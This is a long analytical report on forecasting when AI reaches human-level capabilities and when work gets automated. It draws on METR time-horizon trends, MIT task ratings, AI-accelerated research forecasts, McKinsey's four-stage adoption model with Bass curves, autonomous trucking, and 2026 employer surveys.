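| Target of 167 hours | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
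|---|---|---|
| 50 percent success | 17.5 months | 31 months |
| 80 percent success | 27 months | 47 months |
| 95 percent success | 37 months | 65 months |

Requiring 80 percent success adds 2.3 doublings, which delays the date by 9 months on the faster trend and 16 on the slower one. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar, so the delay should stay about the same as systems improve. The 95 percent row is more speculative. METR doesn't report horizons for very high success rates because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

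### Ordinary work

METR has also compared horizons across domains and found similar exponential growth outside software, but at very different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a system's horizon for some kind of office work is a hundredth of its horizon for software, the office-work horizon is 6.6 doublings behind, or 27 months at four months per doubling. This estimate assumes that both horizons grow at the same pace, which the forecaster would have to check.

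The broadest evidence on ordinary work comes from MIT's FutureTech research group. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) selected tasks from O*NET, the US occupational database, for which a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. They wrote 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 such tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them, producing more than 60,000 ratings.

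| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers at this level or above |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Good enough to use without edits | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 50% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

These shares cover all 41 models, including small and old ones. The best models of mid-2024 produced usable answers for about 60 percent of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70 percent. Mertens and colleagues project that it will reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on task length. For answers as good as an average worker's, they project 85 to 96 percent.

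The method uses the S-curve described above. Going from 60 to 70 percent in 15 months raises the log-odds by 0.44, and continuing at that pace gives about 92 percent at the start of 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat their projection as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

The study can show how fast AI is improving, but not when it will reach the median human level, because it has no human answers for comparison. Treating "as good as an average worker's" as the median would give a date around 2030, but average workers don't produce average work every time. If the same people had rated real workers' answers, an average worker might have reached level 8 only a little more than half the time, and the models' 50 percent would already be close to that.

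The tasks were also easier than most jobs in some respects. Every prompt contained all the information required, answers could be no longer than 700 words, and no task involved opening files or going back to a client with questions.

Success rates fell much less with task length in the MIT study than in METR's data. If the success rate starts at 60 percent, making a task ten times as long would lower it to about 53 percent in the MIT study, but to about 34 percent on the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data. They tested whether METR's very short tasks or errors in the reported times could explain the difference, and found both explanations unlikely. A better explanation may be that METR's tasks have definite solutions, while ordinary work is more open-ended and requires a wider mix of skills.

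The flatter slope changes how a forecaster should express progress. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task the models they tested could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This seems faster than METR's trend, but when length hardly affects success, even a small improvement doubles the feasible length several times. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years and better reflects the change an office manager would notice.

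Companies that build AI have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. If progress continues at that pace along an S-curve, the rate will reach 80 percent around August 2027. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

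In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

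Some of the gap comes from how human time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about threefold. A forecaster planning for a real workplace shouldn't ignore that gap, and the best way to address it is to measure horizons on the workplace's own tasks.

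### When AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters who use a constant doubling time assume that the pace of research will stay the same. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI to speed up its own development, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

The effect on a date can be large. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Compared with a constant four-month doubling time, going from 8 to 167 hours takes about 15 months instead of 17.5, but ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. Mathematically, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 40 months. Real growth has limits, but the example shows why people who agree about last year's progress can make very different forecasts for 2030.

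The group's forecasts originally used METR's horizons to estimate when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate.

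They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", which is how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubled every six months, it would reach 4 after a year and a half, and the programmers would work five times as fast. Uplift is closer to the event they are forecasting, but few outsiders can check it.

METR, an outside group, then spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. Anthropic's combined score on many tests rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR put the ratio at 1.9, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions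 about the difficulty of the questions. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, since 80 percent of a 0.9 gain is 0.72. That put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of very rapid progress. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all the authors now expect 2027 to bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

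The input is uncertain. By the same arithmetic, if progress were only 1.1 times as fast as before, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.08, which is hardly an acceleration. If progress were 2.9 times as fast, AI's contribution would be a factor of 2.5.

Critics question both the cause of the faster progress and the projected date. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. METR considered and rejected computing power as the explanation, but the public can't fully check its reasoning. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the argument for the 80 percent figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. The estimate also covers only abilities that are easy to measure, and AI was weaker at research judgement in METR's tests.

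In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. This disagreement makes little practical difference, because someone who gives 45 percent and someone who gives 60 should prepare for much the same possibilities.

The forecast matters for other capabilities because faster research would shorten their doubling times too. The effect should be strongest for text and software. Better algorithms would also help a robot decide how to grip a raspberry, but someone would still have to build, test and repair its hand.

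### Which capabilities have a usable trend

A usable trend requires results on the same measure over several years, room for scores to rise, and a human score on that measure for comparison. Few of McKinsey's 18 capabilities come close to meeting these requirements.

| Evidence | Capabilities | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A long series on one scale | Logical reasoning and problem solving | Covers software and other technical tasks, not everyday problems |
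| A short series for whole tasks | Natural-language understanding; natural-language generation; retrieving information; optimising and planning; articulating and displaying output | One or two years of data, with several capabilities mixed together |
| Older tests close to their ceiling | Recognising known patterns and categories; sensory perception | Little room to show further progress |
| Scattered results | Generating novel patterns and categories; creativity; coordinating with multiple agents; social and emotional reasoning; social and emotional output; fine motor skills; gross motor skills; navigation; mobility | Tasks and conditions differ from one study to the next |
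| No series | Social and emotional sensing | No repeated test with faces, voices and a human comparison |

Even the strongest entry needs careful interpretation, because software tasks require planning and reading as well as coding. The short series include the MIT ratings and the Remote Labor Index.

A forecaster could build a trend for emotional sensing without waiting for years. METR placed old and new models on one graph by giving them the same tasks. Similarly, a researcher could show 300 clips of real conversations to a few hundred nurses or salespeople, and to every model since 2023 that accepts video and is still available. Four or five models released over three years would give a rough slope. Some of the clips would have to be very hard, or models would score near the maximum before the trend became useful.

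For dexterity, the equivalent is to test each new robot on the same set of objects with the same time limit. Old robots are harder to obtain than old software, so the series may have to start with current robots.

### How earlier extrapolations fared

AI time horizons have grown faster than METR's seven-month doubling trend predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 3.3 hours by the time Claude Opus 4.6 was released a year later, but METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, and even the low end of its range was 5 hours. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, 13 months after Opus 4.6 was released.

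Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported that METR also used that trend in 2025 to project that AI would complete month-long tasks (167 hours) by 2030. If the length of task AI can complete was one hour in February 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches 167 hours in mid-2029. With a doubling time of 131 days, it reaches that length in about October 2027. The projection hasn't been resolved, and METR will need enough month-long tasks to tell whether AI can complete them.

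Forecasts of a sudden jump have overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). GPT-5, released that month, reached less than half of that, even by the revised estimate. METR's estimates first passed eight hours about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt then erred in the other direction by expecting AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

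The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. At the end of that year the group moved its dates later, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate as "around 2030". By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November forecast then returned to 2027, but for the more demanding milestone of a superhuman researcher. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives this quickly, but a date that moves by years within months is a poor basis for irreversible decisions.

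In software, extrapolations have missed by about a year or less, while researchers' survey dates for advanced mathematics missed by decades. This comparison overstates extrapolation's advantage, because the extrapolations covered only a year or two. METR's old trend implied a 25-month wait for a 12-hour horizon, about twice the actual wait of 12 months. Until there is a longer record, a forecaster could allow for a factor-of-two error in either direction. The 17.5-month wait in the worked example would then become a range of roughly 9 to 35 months, and a ten-year wait would become 5 to 20 years.

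## From capability dates to automated work

A forecaster might expect machines to match the median worker's dexterity in 2032, but an employer wants to know when machines will do the work. McKinsey's 2017 study gets from one date to the other in four stages:

1. Technology reaches the required level in every capability the activity needs.
2. Developers turn those capabilities into a product for the activity. This takes one year on average in the early scenario and nine in the late one.
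3. The cost of the product falls to the cost of the labour it would replace.
4. Employers adopt it along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Adoption reaches 50 percent after about 5 years in the early scenario and 16 in the late one.

An activity can't pass the first stage until the last capability it needs arrives. That is the binding capability, and the dates of the others don't affect when the activity passes.

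### One activity through the four stages

An optician's assistant who adjusts a customer's glasses has to understand the complaint, work out which part of the frame is causing it, and bend the metal without snapping it. Suppose, using invented dates, machines reach the required level of language understanding in 2023, problem solving in 2025 and fine motor skill in 2032. Fine motor skill is the binding capability because machines reach it last, so no machine can do the whole activity before 2032.

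If language understanding had arrived in 2028 instead of 2023, the date for automating the activity would still be 2032. Faster progress in dexterity would bring that date forward, but even if machines could bend frames in 2020, the activity could not be automated until problem solving arrived in 2025.

For the third stage, suppose the machine costs $40 an hour when it goes on sale and the assistant costs $25. In the early scenario, the machine's cost falls by 10 percent a year and drops below $25 after five years. In the late scenario, it falls by 5 percent a year and drops below $25 after ten years.

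| Stage | Early scenario | Late scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All three capabilities reach the required level | 2032 | 2032 |
| A product goes on sale | 2033 | 2041 |
| It costs less than the assistant | 2038 | 2051 |
| Adoption reaches 50 percent | 2043 | 2067 |

The two scenarios share a capability date but end 24 years apart. A forecaster who spends months choosing between 2030 and 2032 for dexterity, but takes the later stages from a table of averages, is therefore reducing the smaller source of error.

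Wages matter almost as much. In a country with the same technology but where the assistant costs $8 an hour, the machine's price must fall 10 percent a year for 16 years before it is cheaper than the assistant, and the early date for 50 percent adoption moves from 2043 to 2054.

McKinsey repeats this calculation for about 2,000 activities and adds up the hours. If adjusting glasses takes a tenth of an assistant's working time, 50 percent adoption automates 5 percent of the hours in that occupation. This changes the assistant's job slightly, but not enough to be noticeable in employment statistics.

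The binding-capability rule also helps explain why McKinsey's estimates are lower for physical work. According to Yee and colleagues, 65 percent of American working hours require only nonphysical capabilities, and agents could do about 68 percent of that work, or 44 percent of all hours. The other 35 percent also require physical capabilities, and robots could do about 37 percent of that work, or 13 percent of all hours. All work requires some thinking, so a physical activity can't be automated until machines have both the physical and the nonphysical capabilities it requires.

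### When the capability dates are uncertain

Most capability dates are uncertain, and the rule then becomes harder to apply. Suppose an activity needs three capabilities, each with a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them arrive by then is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent

If all three depend on the same breakthrough, and so arrive together or are delayed together, the chance is 50 percent. The capability forecasts are the same in both cases, but an employer would plan very differently for a one-in-eight chance than for a 50 percent chance.

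The actual chance usually falls somewhere in between. If language and reasoning arrive together because the same models supply both, and dexterity arrives independently, the chance is 25 percent.

Taking the latest of the three central dates therefore gives too early a date, unless the capabilities' arrival dates are closely correlated or one capability is clearly far behind the others. Suppose each capability has a central date of 2030 with a standard deviation of five years, and the dates are independent. The activity then does not reach an even chance of being possible until about 2034. This problem does not arise in the glasses example, because two of the capabilities have already arrived and only dexterity remains uncertain.

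In McKinsey's early and late scenarios, either all capabilities arrive early or all arrive late. That assumption is too strong for an activity that combines conversation with delicate handwork, and the early date for such an activity deserves less confidence than the early date for either capability alone.

### The adoption curve

The S-curve in the fourth stage has a standard mathematical form, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer products. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and f the rate at which F is growing. The Bass equation is

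f / (1 − F) = p + qF

The left side is the rate at which people who haven't yet adopted do so. Some adopt regardless of what others do, at the rate p. The rest copy others, at a rate qF that rises as more of their neighbours and competitors have the product. At the start F is zero, so only p matters. Later, copying accounts for most adoption, and growth slows when few people remain to adopt.

Solving the equation from a start at zero gives

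F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

Setting F to one half and rearranging gives the time to half adoption:

t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

Typical values from studies of consumer products are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. The ratio q/p is then 12.7. Adding 2 gives 14.7, whose natural logarithm is 2.69, and dividing that by p + q = 0.41 gives about 6.5 years. This is near the fast end of McKinsey's range of 5 to 16 years. Multiplying p and q by the same factor changes the speed of adoption but not the ratio, and this gives curves for both ends of the range.

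| Years after adoption starts | Half adoption at 5 years | Half adoption at 6.5 years | Half adoption at 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 10 | 94% | 81% | 24% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 67% |

In the second year the three curves differ by only nine percentage points, which a survey with loosely worded questions could easily miss. By the tenth year they differ by 70 points. Adoption data from the early years are therefore a poor guide to which curve a technology is on, though that is when employers most want to know.

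F is also a share of eventual adopters, who may be far fewer than all employers. If only 60 percent of opticians ever adopt the machine, half adoption means 30 percent of opticians. Nobody knows this ceiling on adoption in advance, and fitting a curve to early data can't determine it, because a fast curve with a low ceiling looks much the same at first as a slower curve with a high one.

Sixteen years isn't an upper limit either. Yee and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread. Cloud computing, which lets companies rent computers over the internet, had been widely available since the mid-2000s, but in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications that way. McKinsey's slow curve would have put adoption above 50 percent by then. Many more companies used the cloud for something, and running most applications there is a strict test, but so is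 automating half of working time.

### The shares and the midpoint dates

Of the model's two kinds of result, technical automation potential comes from the first stage alone, while adoption dates come from all four.

In the 2017 model's midpoint scenario, employers would by around 2055 have automated half of the work activities that existed in 2017 (McKinsey's later comparison puts the date at 2053). The 2023 model's midpoint is 2045. The capability dates moved earlier by 16 years on average, but the adoption date moved by only about ten. The four stages should produce this difference, because better language models don't directly shorten the third and fourth stages and don't help automate activities that require more dexterity than machines have.

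The potential shares look like a series that rises and then falls.

| Published | Share of working hours | Workers covered | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 49% | Worldwide | Single estimate |
| 2023 | 60 to 70% | Worldwide | Early |
| 2025 | 57% | United States | Late (early: 65%) |
| 2026 | 58% | Ten European countries | Late |

The apparent fall in these numbers after 2023 comes from a change of scenario, not from AI becoming less capable. In a note, Yee and colleagues give 60 to 70 percent as the early scenario for the world, and the matching American figure, 65 percent, is in the middle of that range.

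The mix of workers also differs. An economy with more farm labourers and fewer accountants has a different automation potential even when the technology is identical. The difference between 57 and 58 percent is an example. Johansson and colleagues estimate that agents could do the same share of work hours in both places, and robots one percentage point more in Europe. Both editions describe 2024, so the difference doesn't reflect progress in AI.

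A proper series would apply the same scenario to the same country's hours in each edition and change only the ratings of the technology. Without such a series, the safest use of the shares is to compare occupations within a single edition.

A third kind of number is the share of work hours expected to change. *McKinsey partner says up to 50% of work hours could be transformed* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes Anu Madgavkar, who co-wrote the 2025 study, as expecting 30 to 50 percent of a person's work hours to "transform and change" within three to five years. If an accountant spends an hour checking a machine's draft instead of writing one, that hour has changed, but the accountant still works it. This forecast could therefore come true with very little automation in the sense of the four stages.

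The 2025 study also includes an adoption forecast for 2030, but it is in dollars, which makes it much harder to check than a share of wages. Yee and colleagues estimate that agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion of value a year in the United States by then, in the midpoint scenario. They added up the wages for the hours that employers would have automated. Average pay across the occupations in the study is about $68,000, and the United States has roughly 155 million employees, so the total wage bill is about $10.5 trillion. The forecast therefore implies that employers will have automated work worth about 27 percent of wages by 2030, close to half of the technical potential.

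### Heavy trucks

In 2017, McKinsey used heavy truck driving as one of its examples of how automation passes through the stages. It is a good test because the work is common and well paid, and it is easy to tell whether a truck has a driver.

McKinsey's early dates were too optimistic. In FreightWaves' *IAA 2018*, a report from a commercial vehicle trade fair, the firm's consultant Heid expected highly automated driving by 2020 in geofenced areas (areas with a fixed digital boundary). Heid also expected platooning, in which trucks follow each other closely under electronic control, on highways four or five years after the fair, though still with a driver.

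The first forecast was about five years early if it meant public roads, since the driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston began in 2025. The forecast was easier to meet if a mine or a port counts as a geofenced area.

McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* (2024) reported that timelines for vehicles that need no human supervision had slipped by two to three years on average. It projects a period of "constrained autonomy" from 2027 to 2040, in which trucks would drive themselves only on the highway between transfer hubs, and people would drive the first and last stretches through towns.

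Driving a truck from a factory to a shop requires a machine to handle motorways, junctions, cyclists and loading bays, so the whole trip can't be automated until the machine can handle the hardest of these. The hubs split the journey so that one leg needs only motorway driving and can be automated sooner. The Dallas–Houston service started two years before McKinsey's period was due to begin, so by this later forecast the technology is slightly ahead of schedule.

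A truck that can drive itself still has to pass the second and third stages. McKinsey says manufacturers need trucks with backup systems for braking and steering, sensors in large quantities at viable prices, and software that can handle rare situations. Converting existing trucks costs too much because it requires fundamental changes to the vehicle.

Transport Topics' *McKinsey Looks Toward Tech-Driven Future for Trucking* reports that the firm expects autonomous trucks to pay for themselves after 2030, counting all ownership costs. The 2024 article puts the cost shift in their favour after 2035 and adds that savings vary with distance, so some routes could become profitable years before others.

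For the fourth stage, McKinsey projects that autonomous trucks will make up 13 percent of heavy trucks on American roads in 2035. An owner who can't convert an old truck has to wait until it needs replacing, whereas the Bass curve describes buyers who can adopt whenever they like. The typical Bass curve reaches 13 percent in under three years, which would allow a start in 2032. If a truck lasts ten years, though, the fleet replaces a tenth of its vehicles each year, and reaching 13 percent between 2030 and 2035 would require about a quarter of all new trucks to be driverless throughout those five years. Even if every new truck were driverless, replacing half the fleet would take five years.

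Buyers will also adopt at different speeds. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, McKinsey expects in its 2026 outlook that the most sophisticated North American fleets, which have the scale and data to fit autonomous trucks into their networks, will benefit first. Smaller fleets would follow once the large ones had shown an advantage.

In 2026, then, driverless trucking has passed the first stage for some motorways and is partway through the second.

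### What firms reported in 2026

McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026 is the best recent evidence on AI adoption in office work, but its results depend heavily on what counts as adoption. IDM reports that nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, which would put AI near the top of its S-curve. But 44 percent were scaling it across the enterprise, and no more than 12 percent were scaling agents in any single function. Only 37 percent attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier.

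The survey repeats some questions each year, so it shows the speed of adoption as well as the level. The last column below shows the level the typical Bass curve (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) would reach one year after passing the 2025 figure, assuming every organisation eventually adopts.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Bass curve after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI across the enterprise, all organisations | 38% | 44% | 49% |
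| Scaling agents in at least one function, large organisations | 27% | 40% | 37% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function, smaller organisations | 22% | 22% | 32% |

Large organisations (those with at least $1 billion in annual revenue) are adopting agents about as fast as consumers took up a typical new product. They are three points ahead of that product's adoption curve, which is within sampling error because only about 600 respondents work for such organisations. Adoption at smaller organisations has stalled ten points below the curve, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. A single curve for the whole economy misses this split, which McKinsey also expects for trucks.

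None of these figures measures hours. If the 12 percent of organisations scaling agents in IT have each automated a fifth of their IT work, which is a guess, agents are doing 2.4 percent of IT hours, and IT is the function where they are most common. McKinsey's midpoint scenario for 2030 is 27 percent of wages. S-curves start slowly and then steepen. If the ceiling is the technical potential of 57 percent, the typical Bass curve takes about five years to rise from 2.4 to 27 percent, so IT would reach that level in 2031. Manufacturing, where 3 percent of organisations are scaling agents, would take longer. The 2026 data are therefore compatible with the midpoint scenario in the leading functions, but suggest that its date is early for the economy as a whole.

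Employers' forecasts have been less reliable than their reports of current use. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year. In 2026, 14 percent of those at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a decline. Yet the share expecting a reduction in the coming year has risen to 39 percent. If the actual share is again lower by the same proportion, about 17 percent will see a reduction.

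### Objections to the model

The model treats activities as fixed, because Yee and colleagues determine the capabilities an activity needs from how people currently perform it. But machines often do a job differently. A dishwasher cleans plates without the dexterity of a person at a sink, and a supermarket's self-checkout gives the cashier's handwork to the customer. In the example of the glasses, a company could scan the customer's face and print a frame that never needs bending. Dexterity would then no longer determine the date for the first stage, which would move from 2032 to 2025.

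This objection means that the binding-capability rule can give dates that are much too late. The rule can also give dates that are too early, because redesigning work creates new activities, such as checking a machine's output, that aren't on the list of 2,000. McKinsey replies that its shares describe the current mix of tasks and are not a forecast, and that the largest gains come from redesigning whole workflows. This reply concedes the objection. It defends the estimate of technical potential but not the 2045 midpoint, which is a forecast based on the same fixed list.

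The model assumes that automation doesn't affect wages. If machines take over much of an occupation, the remaining workers may accept lower pay, and the machines would then have to become even cheaper to replace them. If the assistant cost $20 an hour instead of $25, the optician's machine would need seven years of price cuts in the early scenario instead of five, which is a small delay compared with the 24-year range.

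Wages can also rise, which would bring the crossover forward. Johansson and colleagues describe a shrinking, ageing workforce and persistent labour shortages in Europe, which would push wages up. McKinsey includes labour costs among the influences on adoption but leaves the effects of automation on employment outside its analysis. A forecaster studying one occupation in one country can allow for wage changes by running the third stage with two or three different wages. This doesn't work for the whole economy, because the wages depend on how much automation happens everywhere else.

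The most serious objection is that the range of 5 to 16 years comes from past technologies. Electricity required new wiring and industrial robots required new factories, but an office can start using a language model in an afternoon. If software spreads faster than machinery, the range will be too long for much of the work that agents can do.

McKinsey's best answer is the cloud, which spread slowly even though it is also software. It was easy to install, but companies struggled to move their old systems onto it. According to IDM, McKinsey associate partner Tara Balakrishnan argues similarly in the 2026 survey report that AI adoption is increasingly limited by how much change an organisation can absorb. The survey supports this, since nearly every organisation uses AI somewhere but few have rebuilt a function around it.

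The answer works less well for the second stage. In the same survey, 32 percent of organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. When a company can write its own claims-sorting program in a few weeks, nine years is implausibly long for turning a capability into a product, and even one year may be too long. The third stage still applies to software, though. About 20 percent of respondents said operating costs, including charges for each use of a model, limited how much AI their organisations used.

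A forecaster can therefore use different delays for software and robots. For an activity that needs only text, such as drafting replies to routine complaints, a reasonable starting range would be a few months for the second stage and 5 to 10 years to half adoption. For an activity that needs a robot, the longer delays still fit the evidence, because someone has to build each robot and owners will keep their existing machines until they wear out.

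## Deciding what an estimate can support

A capability date, or an adoption date built on it, can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. People have used McKinsey's estimates to argue about social skills, brief transport planners and give career advice, but the estimates support some of these uses much better than others.

### How people have used the dates

In the 2023 Deseret News article on McKinsey's revised dates, Brent Orrell argues that machines with good social skills could help people who lack them. He says the workforce's biggest deficit is in "soft" skills, such as reading other people and handling conflict. He compares an AI coach for people who struggle with these skills to a wheelchair for people who can't walk. The article cites a Stanford University study in which a chat tool greatly improved the work of less-skilled customer service staff, largely by helping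 them deal with frustrated callers.

This argument doesn't depend on McKinsey's dates, because a call-centre worker at the 20th percentile of social skill would benefit from a coach with median skill, and the tool in the Stanford study already existed. The dates matter only for Orrell's claim that AI will "likely" outperform three-quarters of the workforce in these skills by the mid-2030s. McKinsey states no probability for its ranges, so they can't support the word "likely".

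The Southern California Association of Governments, which plans transport for the region around Los Angeles, received a more cautious version, which is on its website. This McKinsey slide presentation, *A future that works* (Kane, 2017), has the same title as the 2017 study but lists the 18 capabilities without dating any of them. Kane shows an early and a late scenario, and says that adoption will take decades and its timing is very uncertain.

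McKinsey's estimates support that claim, and planners can use the two scenarios to check whether a new freight road would be worth building in both. But planners can't get a local number of jobs from the slides, which give automation potential for the United States as a whole: about 60 percent for transportation and warehousing, 73 percent for accommodation and food services, and 27 percent for educational services. A planner who multiplied the region's warehouse jobs by 60 percent would be treating hours that technology could in principle automate as jobs that will disappear. Kane reports that fewer than 5 percent of occupations consist entirely of activities that technology could automate.

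Career advice is the weakest use of these estimates. McKinsey's *Unpacking the State of AI and its Impact on Workforce Development* (2024), a presentation on the website of the University of Georgia's institute of government, recommends "future-proof skills", including socioemotional understanding. It lists dental hygienist and special education teacher among the occupations with little expected automation. But the supporting figures are midpoint estimates that stop at 2030. A student who started a four-year degree in 2025 would graduate in 2029, a year before the estimates end.

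The figures can support "little automation by 2030, in the midpoint scenario", but "future-proof" is a much stronger claim. McKinsey's own 2023 estimates had AI reaching median human performance in social and emotional reasoning by about 2033. The advice may still be good, because patients may want a person beside them even if a machine is better at judging their mood. But that is a prediction about what patients will want, and estimates of when AI will reach a capability are not evidence for it.

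The same presentation says generative AI has brought widespread automation forward by ten years, without giving a range. McKinsey's range for automating half of working time moved ten years earlier at the late end but only five at the early end. One slide says 80 percent of jobs are "significantly exposed" to automation by generative AI, and another says 70 percent.

An OECD note on the future of skills predicted that computers would match the literacy and numeracy of 60 to 70 percent of workers by 2026. This claim is easier to judge because it specifies the skills, the population and the year. AI's results since then suggest that it was right, or too cautious. A school could use it to reconsider how it teaches basic reading and arithmetic. The claim doesn't show that 60 percent of workers are replaceable, since their jobs require much more than these two skills.

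### What different claims need

| Claim | What the estimate must provide | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI will master invoicing before negotiation | An order that holds under different assumptions | Repeated tests of both skills against people |
| This plan would work even if AI progressed quickly | A plausible and demanding scenario | The plan's costs and results in that scenario |
| AI has a 70 percent chance of reaching this level by 2035 | A probability for a clearly defined event | The forecaster's record on similar questions |
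| Automation will eliminate two million jobs by 2030 | Hours automated, by occupation and year | Demand, wages, retirements and new kinds of work |
| This system is too dangerous to release | Measured performance on specific harmful tasks | Safeguards, and what attackers can already do without it |

Ranking capabilities by when AI will reach human performance needs the least precision. In the Skill Change Index, the McKinsey Global Institute ranks digital and information-processing skills as the most exposed to automation, and assisting and caring as the least. McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age* gives index values of about 43 percent at the 25th percentile of skills and 59 percent at the 75th in its early scenario, and 23 and 33 percent in its midpoint scenario.

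A skill with fairly low exposure in the early scenario scores higher on the index than one with fairly high exposure in the midpoint scenario. A college could use the ranking to review its invoicing course before its coaching course, but it couldn't use the index to decide how much of the invoicing course to cut. Even the ranking needs regular checks, since the order of McKinsey's capability dates changed between 2017 and 2023.

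A scenario for testing a plan doesn't need a probability. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios and deliberately gives no likelihood for any of them. To build the original set in 2023, the office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations, and removed all but 13 as implausible. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so the number of scenarios is no reason to treat each one as 20 percent likely. The scenarios also leave out British government action, so a department can add its own policy and see what would change.

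Two of the 2026 scenarios show why we can't calculate job losses from a capability date. In both, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks, many new roles appear and the economy booms, but in "Transformation Economy", AI displaces workers on a large scale.

Estimates of affected jobs also often count something other than job losses. McKinsey estimated that 12 million Americans would switch careers by 2030 (Fortune, 2023), but that figure includes people who leave for better pay, and McKinsey expected health care alone to add about 5.5 million jobs. *The Age of Uncertainty—and Opportunity* (Orrell and Veldran, 2024) reviews a decade of job forecasts. A 2013 study put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation over two decades, while a 2016 study judged only about 9 percent of jobs across developed countries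 to be automatable. Orrell and Veldran advise students and workers to build a balanced mix of skills, which is sensible partly because it doesn't depend on which forecast is right.

The target should also fit the concern. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, suggests that someone interested in jobs could forecast when machines will be able to replace median-skilled workers in 70 percent of occupations, at the same cost as a human and after 12 months of training. Someone worried about losing control of AI could instead forecast when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker, at any cost, in a few occupations such as AI research, computer security and negotiation. AI could reach the second target many years before the first, since an expensive system excellent at computer security could be dangerous without replacing many workers.

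Evaluators need to test a system directly on harmful tasks before calling it safe or dangerous. Sarma and colleagues point out that whether a new hacking ability helps attackers more than defenders depends on practical barriers to using it. A rating such as "top quartile in logical reasoning" doesn't help evaluators judge which side would benefit more.

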